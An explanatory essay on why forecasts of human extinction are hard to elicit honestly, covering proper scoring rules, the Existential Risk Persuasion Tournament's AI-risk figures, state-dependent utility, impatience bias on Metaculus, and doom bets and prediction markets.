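# How unscorable extinction questions affect forecasters' incentives

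## Why extinction questions are hard to score

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers grade those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Earlier tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. In 2022 researchers applied the format to human extinction. It suits that subject badly because tournaments encourage honest answers partly by rewarding accuracy, and the reward for an accurate extinction forecast may arrive too late for anyone to care about it, or never arrive.

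Forecasters' incentives matter because people quote extinction forecasts in arguments about policy. If forecasters shade their answers to suit the rewards on offer, the published probability reflects the reward scheme as well as their beliefs. An incentive artifact is a change in reported probabilities that comes from how organisers reward forecasters rather than from what forecasters think.

### How a tournament makes honesty pay

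On an ordinary question, the organisers set the wording and a deadline, and forecasters submit probabilities. After the deadline, the organisers resolve the question by determining whether the event happened. A formula then scores each probability, and forecasters receive money or a place in the rankings based on their scores.

The choice of formula matters because even an obvious one can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose the organisers paid each forecaster in proportion to the probability they had put on whatever happened. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect 0.58 units from an honest report (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and 0.70 units from reporting zero.

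A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by issuing the forecast they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The most widely used strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so the best possible score is 0 and all others are negative. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025),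 John McCarthy characterised the whole family of proper scoring rules mathematically in 1956, and by the 1970s researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology were using them to assess forecasts.

Take the forecaster who believes 30% again, and compare an honest report with a report of 10% under the Brier score.

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average, for someone who believes 30% |
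| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The honest report has a better average Brier score than the low one, 0.21 compared with 0.25 (lower is better). It also has a better average logarithmic score, −0.61 compared with −0.76 (higher is better).

In general, if a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists as a basic property of the score that only the true probability minimises its expected value.

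The table also shows why honest forecasts score better on average. The event does not happen seven times in ten, and in those cases the forecaster who said 10% beats the one who said 30%. The lower forecast does worse on average only because it takes a much larger penalty in the other three cases. Without penalties in those cases, forecasters no longer have a scoring incentive to be honest.

Payment also has to rise in step with the score, because a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to earn a good average score but not always the best way to win a contest. Suppose a single prize goes to the forecaster with the best score, and a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance faces one rival who has also said 30%. The forecaster does better to say 10%, because that wins if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster considers 70% likely.

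### Three ways a question escapes its score

All of this assumes that someone eventually learns the answer and can act on it. A question can fail to meet that condition in three distinct ways.

A question may have no observable answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many Americans would die during the COVID-19 pandemic with a mask mandate and how many would die without one. Only one of those outcomes can be observed. Asking two conditional questions and scoring the one whose condition comes true does not solve the problem. A forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because they expect governments to impose mandates when an outbreak is at its worst. The paper proposes asking instead what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with all else equal. This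 isolates the causal effect, but the answer can never be checked, because the government will not in fact act at that instant.

A different problem arises when a question can be scored, but only after the forecaster's lifetime. Someone aged 40 in 2022 would turn 118 in 2100. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that it is very hard to make people care whether they will get $10 for being right about 2100. Larger sums would also be heavily discounted. At an interest rate of 3% a year, $100 payable in 2100 was worth about $10 in 2022, even to a forecaster who cared about their heirs as much as themselves.

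Delayed scoring weakens the reward for every answer equally, so it doesn't push forecasts up or down, but it leaves more room for other influences, such as habit, loyalty to a theory or the wish to look sensible. It also deprives forecasters of the feedback they learn from. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier work by Tetlock in which forecasters made stronger, more theory-driven predictions when feedback was slow. This tendency was strongest among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who reason from one big idea.

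The last defect, which is unique to questions about human extinction, is that a "yes" leaves nobody to pay or collect. If humanity is still around at the deadline, an official can resolve the question as "no" and score everyone, but if humanity is extinct, nobody is scored. The missing scores are exactly the ones that penalized the low report in the worked example, so this defect, unlike delay, pushes forecasts in one direction, toward lower probabilities.

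"Will humans go extinct by 2100?" does have an observable answer, at least in principle, so it escapes the first problem. It has both of the others. Now compare "Will more than 10% of humanity die within a five-year period by 2100?" With a world population of about eight billion, a "yes" means more than 800 million deaths, but it is compatible with some seven billion people still being alive. Payments might be a low priority in such a world, but somebody could count the dead and settle the question. What that question suffers from is the delay. (The separation is not perfectly clean, because most ways of going extinct would also count as catastrophes, so a small share of the "yes" outcomes leaves no one to pay here too.)

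If a question asks about extinction by 2030, the deadline is near enough for a forecaster to care about the reward, but a correct "yes" would still go unpaid because no one would be left to pay or collect it.

### The tournament that asked

The main evidence on how forecasters answer such questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants gave probabilities for extinction and catastrophe from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered dozens of other questions. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally they reviewed other teams' forecasts. The organisers also asked for written reasons and offered prizes for persuasive ones.

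*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Some of the institute's web pages swap the two numbers, including a summary of the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. But the table in that summary shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

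The expert group had 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. They were volunteers, and about 500 people applied. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the group was in many ways a convenience sample, which can't be assumed to represent experts in general. The effective altruism movement devotes much of its attention to existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

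Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give each group's median forecast for AI, with AI specialists as the experts. The figures for all causes together come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In these questions, "extinction" includes the world population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

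| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | about 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | about 2 |

The expert medians on AI come from only 29 or 30 people, so a handful of different recruits could have moved them noticeably. The groups are further apart on extinction than on catastrophe when the gap is measured as a ratio, but the reverse is true in percentage points. On AI, the gap is about 2.6 points for extinction and nearly 10 for catastrophe.

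The groups agreed about extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid strike, and both put the chance by 2100 at around 0.004%. That question has the same distant deadline as the one about AI, and it too would leave nobody to pay after a "yes". Unscorable questions evidently don't produce disagreement by themselves. But asteroids leave a record from which anyone can work out a rough base rate, and AI does not, so a bad incentive had less room to distort the forecasts.

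None of the probabilities for 2100 has been tested, and none will be for a long time. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, all on short-run matters such as AI benchmark scores and the cost of green hydrogen. The next batch resolves in 2030. For the long-run questions, the organisers used other rewards instead, mainly paying participants to predict what others would say. The table shows participants' own beliefs, for which nobody paid them.

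Even if someone could score extinction forecasts, ordinary scoring would do little to discourage misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes the experts' 3% for AI extinction but reports the superforecasters' 0.38%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for that misreport is (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. The penalty for saying 10% instead of 30% was 0.04, nearly sixty times as much. An eightfold understatement of extinction risk would therefore barely change a forecaster's average score. The logarithmic score does better, with an expected penalty of about 0.036, against 0.154 in the earlier example. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended logarithmic scoring for tournaments on existential risk for these reasons. But even a severe penalty for understating the risk gives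 forecasters no incentive to be accurate if it applies only after everyone is dead.

The rewards that usually keep forecasters honest were weak or absent on the questions where the two groups differed most. The organisers have suggested that this helps explain why four months of discussion moved neither side much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues write that this result is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell.

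Missing or odd rewards could bias forecasts in several ways. They might lower estimates, since nobody can penalize a forecaster for having underestimated the risk of extinction. They might raise estimates if warning of extinction earns attention or respect now, or move everyone toward a shared figure if the money goes to those who predict others' answers. Any of these effects could distort the forecasts without producing a gap between superforecasters and experts, because both groups took part under the same rules. Incentives could explain the gap only if they affected one group more strongly than the other or moved the two in opposite directions.

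## Payments that can be collected only if humanity survives

Nobody can pay or collect after human extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about money can ignore that outcome. Their best report is a zero probability of extinction, whatever they believe.

### How unequal weights change the best report

A report of zero is the extreme case of an effect that appears whenever a payment matters more to the forecaster in one outcome than in the other. Let w1 be the value of a dollar to the forecaster if the event happens, and w0 its value if the event doesn't happen. For a forecaster who believes p and reports q, the expected Brier penalty, weighted by how much each outcome's money matters, is

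w1·p·(1 − q)² + w0·(1 − p)·q²

Raising q shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when w1·p·(1 − q) = w0·(1 − p)·q, which gives

q = w1·p / (w1·p + w0·(1 − p))

The same formula holds for the logarithmic score and every other strictly proper rule. Weighting the two outcomes affects the forecaster's choice in the same way as changing their probabilities in that proportion, so the rule rewards reporting the changed probability. The reported odds are the odds the forecaster believes multiplied by w1/w0.

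| Value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if not (w1/w0) | Best report for someone who believes 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | about 1.1% |
| 0 | 0% |

Even the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens doesn't change the last row. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, also points out that proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only for forecasters who are risk-neutral and ignore the longer-run effects of what they say.

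The weight can also exceed 1. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, survivors might be poor and value an extra dollar more than they do now, or they might find little to buy with it. A forecaster who believes such a catastrophe has a 12% chance would report about 21% if they expected money to be worth twice as much afterwards, and about 6% if they expected it to be worth half as much. One can therefore only guess whether the incentive raises or lowers forecasts of catastrophe, but it always lowers forecasts of extinction unless the forecaster is paid in advance, as in some bets.

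### An old problem in decision theory

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of money to a person depends on which state of the world occurs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through an example that Robert Aumann put to the statistician Leonard Savage in private letters. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon and knows the procedure, so she wants his estimate of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome and tries to infer his probabilities from the bets he prefers.

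Suppose he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If his wife's death would leave him too devastated to care about money, he would see no point in betting that she will die, and the theorist would conclude that he thinks the operation can't fail. If he would enjoy each dollar half as much after her death, his bets would imply a one-in-three chance of failure. In both cases his choices satisfy every consistency condition in Savage's theory, so the theorist can't detect the mistake from them.

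The distortion is hard to undo because, as Baccelli explains, infinitely many combinations of probabilities and values produce the same choices. A report of 1.1% might come from someone who believes 1.1% and cares equally about both outcomes, or someone who believes 10% and discounts the "yes" outcome tenfold.

In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed the problem for several ways of eliciting probabilities, including lotteries and scoring rules. They found that elicited probabilities can misrepresent an expert's beliefs when the expert has other stakes in the event and values an extra dollar differently at different levels of wealth. Their "no-stakes condition" requires that the expert have no other stake in the outcome. No forecaster can meet that condition on a question about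 human extinction.

Two papers offer theoretical ways around the problem. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) gives axioms from which probabilities and state-dependent values can be derived together, and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) proposes an experimental design for eliciting the probabilities. But Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs information beyond the choices a person actually makes, such as what they would prefer in hypothetical situations. Organisers can also ask people what they believe, as the XPT did, but this removes the financial reward for accuracy.

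### How strong the push is

Forecasters know about this loophole. *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) is a question on Metaculus, an online platform that awards points for accurate forecasts, and is due to resolve on 2 January 2100. One commenter, calling the suggestion "pseudo humorous", advised giving the lowest possible probability, because either humanity would survive and the points would be awarded, or nobody would be left to care.

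In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant cited the comment as a reason to distrust Metaculus on long-run questions. Another replied that the strategy has almost no expected benefit. They put the chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100 at 6%, the chance that the user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that a living user would still care about the points at 15%. Multiplied together, these give a chance of roughly one in 10,000. A third participant thought users were somewhat more likely to be alive, but even a tenfold increase would raise the combined chance to only about one in 1,000.

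The community forecast on the extinction question is 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median in the XPT, so it doesn't reveal whether anyone took the advice. The forecasts for AI in the same forum discussion are more informative. Metaculus's aggregate probability that AI would nearly wipe out humanity by 2100 rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. The reward scheme would have had to change to explain that rise, and nothing in the discussion suggests that it did. (The evidence is limited, because "near extinction" there meant a population fall of at least 95%, which could leave some people to award points, and the aggregate gives more weight to forecasters with good records.)

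Money would also give forecasters little reason to misreport. Consider again the forecaster who believes the experts' 3% for extinction from AI but reports the superforecasters' 0.38%, and suppose the organisers subtract $100 from a fixed payment for each unit of penalty. The table shows what the forecaster would gain and lose by misreporting, with each amount multiplied by the probability of the outcome but not discounted for delay.

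| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gain from outcomes in which humanity survives | 8.6 cents | $2.59 |
| Expected loss from outcomes in which it doesn't | 15.5 cents | $6.20 |
| Net cost of the misreport, if the organisers could always pay | 6.9 cents | $3.61 |

The net cost under the Brier score is only about 7 cents because squaring makes small errors much smaller, so the score barely changes near zero. If only survivors collect, the loss in the middle row disappears and the forecaster has a net gain of 8.6 cents. At 3% interest, that sum payable in 2100 was worth less than a cent in 2022.

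The logarithmic score penalizes understatement more heavily than the Brier score does, but the extra penalty applies only if humanity goes extinct, when nobody can collect. If payments are made only when humanity survives, a forecaster gains about thirty times as much from the same understatement under the logarithmic score as under the Brier score. A rule chosen to make forecasters careful about small probabilities would therefore give them a stronger reason to understate the probability of extinction.

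Against these small sums stands whatever reluctance forecasters have to say something they don't believe. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, cite research on belief elicitation that found a strong preference both for being honest and for looking honest. A simple model weighs that preference against the prize. Suppose misreporting costs the forecaster a·(q − p)² in discomfort, where a measures the taste for honesty. The prize, B, is the present value of the money at stake for each unit of Brier score, and the forecaster collects it only if humanity survives. The forecaster then minimises

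a·(q − p)² + B·(1 − p)·q²

and the best report is

q = a·p / (a + B·(1 − p))

| Size of the prize relative to the taste for honesty (B/a) | Best report for someone who believes 3% |
| --- | --- |
| 1/100 | 2.97% |
| 1 | about 1.5% |
| 7 | about 0.39% |

A forecaster who sincerely believes 3% would report the superforecasters' 0.38% only if the discounted prize mattered to them about seven times as much as honesty. Nobody has measured *a* for extinction forecasts, so the model can't be used to tell where real forecasters fall in the table. They probably belong near the top row, because the prize is nearly eighty years away and most participants won't live to collect it. The model may also understate their resistance to misreporting, because it treats a move from 3% to 0.38% as a small lie, while a forecaster who thinks in ratios would see it as an eightfold one.

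When probabilities are small, the forecaster lowers the answer by nearly the same proportion whatever its size. If superforecasters placed the same value on money and on honesty as experts did, this incentive would shrink both groups' figures by nearly the same factor, leaving them about eight times apart.

The person who dismissed the strategy for 2100 conceded that it might matter somewhat on questions with shorter deadlines. A payment of $100 due in 2030 was worth about $79 in 2022, compared with about $10 for one due in 2100, so B is larger and shading in the model increases proportionally. But the gains from shading are smaller because people assign lower probabilities to extinction in the near future. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% would gain about a hundredth of a cent on a $100 Brier stake by reporting zero. Even a slight dislike of lying would outweigh that gain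 if the dislike didn't shrink with the size of the lie.

### Why early payment usually pushes forecasts up

For most events that could happen at any time, delay has the opposite effect. Hoga and Lehmann distinguish scheduled questions, such as who will control the US Senate after an election, from unscheduled ones, such as whether Ukraine will cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. On an unscheduled question, a forecaster can be rewarded for "yes" as soon as the event happens, but for "no" only after the deadline. An impatient forecaster therefore gives more weight to "yes".

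They illustrate this with a best-of-three series in which Alice leads Bob by one win to none. If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 50% chance of winning the series in the next match and a 25% chance of winning it in the last, or 75% in all. If the forecaster values a payment after the next match 10% more than the same payment after the last one, the weighting formula gives a best report of about 76%. If the organisers had asked about Bob, who can win only in the last match, the forecaster would have had a reason to report too low a probability.

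Their main theorem covers forecasts of when an event will happen. The forecaster gives a probability for every possible date, and the organisers use the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. If F(t) is the forecaster's real probability that the event will have happened by time t, and r is the discount rate, the best report is

G(t) = F(t) · E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)]

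Here T is the date of the event, or the deadline if it hasn't happened by then, and E is the average the forecaster expects. The fraction is the average present value of a payment made by time t, divided by the average over all dates. As long as later payments are never worth more than earlier ones, the fraction is never below 1, and the forecaster never gains by reporting less than F(t). Suppose an event is equally likely at any moment before the deadline, and a payment at the deadline is worth 37% of an immediate one. The forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that the event will happen by the halfway point, but does best to report 62%.

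The theorem assumes that the forecaster gets paid when the event happens, so extinction reverses the direction of the bias. An early "yes" on a volcanic eruption brings the reward forward, which makes w1 greater than w0. If humanity goes extinct, the forecaster can't collect the reward, so w1 is zero. A catastrophe that leaves billions of survivors is more like the eruption. An impatient forecaster paid on resolution would therefore have reason to overstate the risk of catastrophe and understate the risk of extinction, even if both questions had the same deadline.

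### Whether impatience explains the data

Hoga and Lehmann tested their theory on Metaculus questions from 2015 to August 2024. They classified 775 yes-or-no questions as scheduled and 798 as unscheduled questions that could resolve early only as "yes". They analyzed about 215,000 forecasts from 202 people who had been active on both kinds. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time on scheduled questions and 17.1% of the time on unscheduled ones.

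The topics of scheduled and unscheduled questions differed a good deal. Elections, for example, accounted for 25.3% of the forecasts on scheduled questions but only 2.8% on unscheduled ones. Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics and compared each person's forecasts across the two kinds of question, and the gap remained. They estimate that an average forecaster would give 32.9% to a scheduled event with a true 30% chance, and 36.4% to an unscheduled event with the same chance. For an unscheduled event with a true 70% chance, the forecast would be 79%.

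The overstatement is well established, at least on this platform, but it's less clear that impatience causes it, because forecasters would have to discount very steeply. Moving from 32.9% to 36.4% multiplies the odds by about 1.17, so a point earned on a "yes" would have to be worth about 17% more than a point earned at the deadline. For the gap at 70%, it would have to be worth about 60% more. The median forecast in the data looked 118 days ahead and the mean 227 days. Even if every "yes" arrived immediately, a 17% difference would mean discounting by about 60% a year over the median period, or 28% over the mean. An ordinary interest rate of 3% a year would move a 30% forecast by only a fraction of a percentage point.

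Some people may be that impatient about points on a website. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) quote a highly ranked CSET-Foretell forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. The forecaster said that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would take five years to resolve, by which time they probably wouldn't care. Sempere and Lawsen took this as a sign that the person had stopped reporting true probabilities.

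Their paper also describes how early events can get too much weight even when forecasters aren't impatient. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the question resolves "yes", but only 2/52 of it if it resolves "no". Forecasts from those weeks therefore count 26 times as much in the "yes" case, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% during them. Sempere and Lawsen think forecasters on such platforms may unintentionally drift toward inflated early forecasts by treating their scores as feedback. Metaculus based its points on the logarithmic score, so this flaw doesn't explain the results there, but a similar quirk in how Metaculus handled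 early resolution could produce the same pattern.

Forecasters may instead sincerely overestimate how much will happen soon. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias tied to unscheduled events would be hard to tell apart from impatience. But on the 197 questions they found that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, forecasts tended to be too low. They consider it implausible that a bias would change direction with the wording of the question.

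That argument rules out a general habit of leaning toward "yes", but not a mistaken belief about the events themselves. Someone who overestimates the chance that a team will be knocked out must underestimate the chance that it will win the cup, however the question is phrased. The pattern was also less clear on these questions, most of which were about sports competitions.

Slow updating is a less convincing explanation for the gap. As time passes without the event, the chance that it will happen by the deadline should usually fall, and people who adjust too little will end up too high. But Hoga and Lehmann found almost the same gap when they kept only each person's first forecast on each question. Comparing first and last forecasts didn't clearly support their own theory either. They expected a larger effect for first forecasts, which have longer to wait, but the difference was smaller than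 the margin of error. They suggest a controlled experiment, which could vary the payment date while keeping the event the same.

Even if impatience causes the whole gap, the Metaculus results can't be applied to extinction forecasts by reversing the sign. The estimated lines for scheduled and unscheduled questions cross at a forecast of about 7%, so the estimated effect is close to zero at the level of most extinction forecasts. Straight lines are only a rough approximation near zero, and other errors may be larger there. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT figures could be too high or too low.

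Hoga and Lehmann consider several remedies for the distortion they describe. Organisers could raise later payments to offset discounting, but no increase would be large enough for extinction, because nobody could collect the payment. For most subjects, Hoga and Lehmann prefer waiting until a fixed date before paying anyone. This would remove the advantage of an early "yes", but forecasters still could not be paid after extinction. Another remedy they discuss is to estimate the distortion and correct the forecasts afterwards. That might work for a forecaster who gives some weight to both outcomes, if the organisers knew the weights. But a forecaster who cares only about the money reports zero whether they believe the risk is 1% or 50%, so no correction can recover their belief.

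## Bets and markets on the end of the world

A forecaster who is paid only if humanity survives does best by reporting a zero chance of extinction. A bet can avoid this problem if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can then spend the money before the predicted extinction, and repays a larger sum if humanity survives.

### Paying the pessimist first

The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is very likely to cause human extinction. Under terms published in January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 straight away (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that no human controls) ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. If either man has died, the debt passes to his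 heirs.

Suppose the optimist pays X now and the pessimist repays Y after T years if the world survives. A pessimist who puts the chance of doom at p expects to repay (1 − p)Y. If r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, that repayment is worth (1 − p)Y / (1 + r)^T today. The bet breaks even when this equals X, which gives

p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T / Y

The pessimist expects to gain if they think doom is more likely than this, and the optimist expects to gain if they think it is less likely. The table applies the formula to the 2017 bet and to a second bet, which Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation and due on the same date in 2030.

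| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

At best, the break-even figure is a lower bound on the pessimist's probability of doom. Someone who is 90% sure of doom would take the same bet as someone who is 50% sure, and wouldn't want to reveal that while negotiating, because the optimist could then ask for a bigger repayment.

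Even the lower bound is doubtful in Yudkowsky's case. He commented under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a public bet, so Yudkowsky asked to bet on something he badly wanted to lose. The terms required Caplan to mention this when announcing the bet.

Another commenter described an older bet with different terms. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky profits on average if the chance of that combination is below 1%. He could put the chance that low because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly be fatal or because he doubts that anyone will build one, and we can't tell which from the bet.

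### Why the bet is so much like a loan

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Commenters on *Betting on bad futures*, an earlier proposal for the same scheme, had already argued that people could bet on doom by borrowing and against it by lending.

This objection seriously weakens the break-even formula, because it means neither side's choice should depend on the probability of doom. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%. He would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of the $200 he would owe under the bet, and in practice he would owe nothing on either if the world had ended. He should therefore prefer the loan however sure of doom he is. Caplan could have lent the $100 elsewhere and had $147 in 2030, which would be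 just as worthless after an apocalypse as Yudkowsky's $200, so he should take the bet whatever he thinks about AI. He more or less said so when he called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

So the 27% threshold applies only to a pessimist who can't borrow any more at 3%. Many people can't, but some of them would find Caplan's terms a bargain even if they thought doom was impossible. Someone who can borrow only at a real rate of 10%, for example, would owe $345 on a $100 loan after 13 years. A person's decision to accept or refuse the 2017 bet may therefore reflect their credit options more than their beliefs about AI.

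The 2026 bet is harder to explain as cheap credit. Repaying double after four years means a real interest rate of about 19%. Someone who could borrow $250 at 10% would owe $366 in 2030, so Caplan's terms cost an extra $134 if the world survives. Colbourn may have thought doom quite likely, valued the publicity, or both. The sums are small enough that publicity alone could explain the bet.

The risk of default reduces the optimist's expected repayment in the same way as the risk of doom. If d is the chance that the pessimist fails to pay in a surviving world, the optimist expects (1 − p)(1 − d)Y. At 3% interest, a 27% chance of default would eliminate Caplan's gain on the 2017 bet even if he were certain that the world would survive. One commenter thought the bet's value depended more on whether both parties would remember and bother to settle than on interest rates or doom. Another suspected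 that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his views on AI. Such a connection is generally plausible, since people who are sure the world will end have little reason to keep savings. The optimist could ask for collateral, but the optimist pays first so that the pessimist can spend the money, and collateral would prevent that.

### Why someone who expects doom may still refuse

Caplan says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, but it is weak against most people who worry about extinction. Someone who would enjoy a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017 should borrow $100 for those 13 years at 3% only if they put the chance of doom by 2030 above 32%, because they must repay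 $147 if the world survives. The median expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%.

Even above the threshold, large loans are dangerous. A pessimist who is 50% sure has an even chance of reaching the deadline in debt, with the money gone. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer Scrooge McDuck objects to the borrowing argument on these grounds, calling heavy debt "Kelly-suboptimal". The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing stakes to maximise the long-run growth of wealth, and it rules out stakes that could ruin the bettor, even at favourable odds. A worried person might more sensibly save a little less for retirement, which nobody else would notice. Others may gain little from being paid early, because their main aim is to prevent the catastrophe and more money wouldn't help them do it.

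Some bettors choose an event that leaves both sides able to settle. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. That side breaks even at a probability of 20% if a dollar matters as much to them when they win as when they lose. But a dollar might matter less to them if they win, because the country would have just become much richer. If it mattered half as much, they would need a probability of 33% to break even.

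### What a market on extinction would show

A prediction market sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. One of each always pays $1 in total, so the two prices add up to about $1, and people read the price of "yes" as a probability.

A "yes" share in a market on human extinction is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end. Apart from making a statement, the only reason to buy one is the hope of selling it after alarming news. That should push the price toward zero, but only if people buy "no", which ties up their money until the deadline. Suppose the deadline is ten years away, the platform pays no interest and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A "no" share is then worth at most about 61 cents, because 61 cents invested at 5% grows to $1 in ten years. If "yes" trades at 30 cents and "no" at 70, even a trader who is certain that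 humanity will survive would earn more by investing the 70 cents elsewhere. The price of "yes" could therefore stay anywhere between zero and about 39 cents without offering anyone an easy profit.

Over longer periods, the price is a poor guide to what traders believe, because they gain little by correcting it. At a 5% annual discount rate, a dollar due in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents in 2026. Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana, has a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In June 2026 it stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to the list of James Dillard's markets in *Manifold Creator*. Buying "no" at 86 and collecting 100 in 2100 returns about 0.2% a year, so a trader who thinks 14% is absurdly high can earn more mana on almost any question that resolves sooner.

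Scrooge McDuck gives both reasons for thinking that such prices are uninformative and behave more like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets called them "mana-weighted polls", which seems about right, since traders count for more if they have more mana or are more willing to tie it up.

Metaculus has no shares to buy, so a sceptic can lower the aggregate forecast without tying up any money. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had contributed to its 1% forecast for human extinction before 2100. That month, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) had a forecast of 2% from 76 people, and *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 2% from 142.

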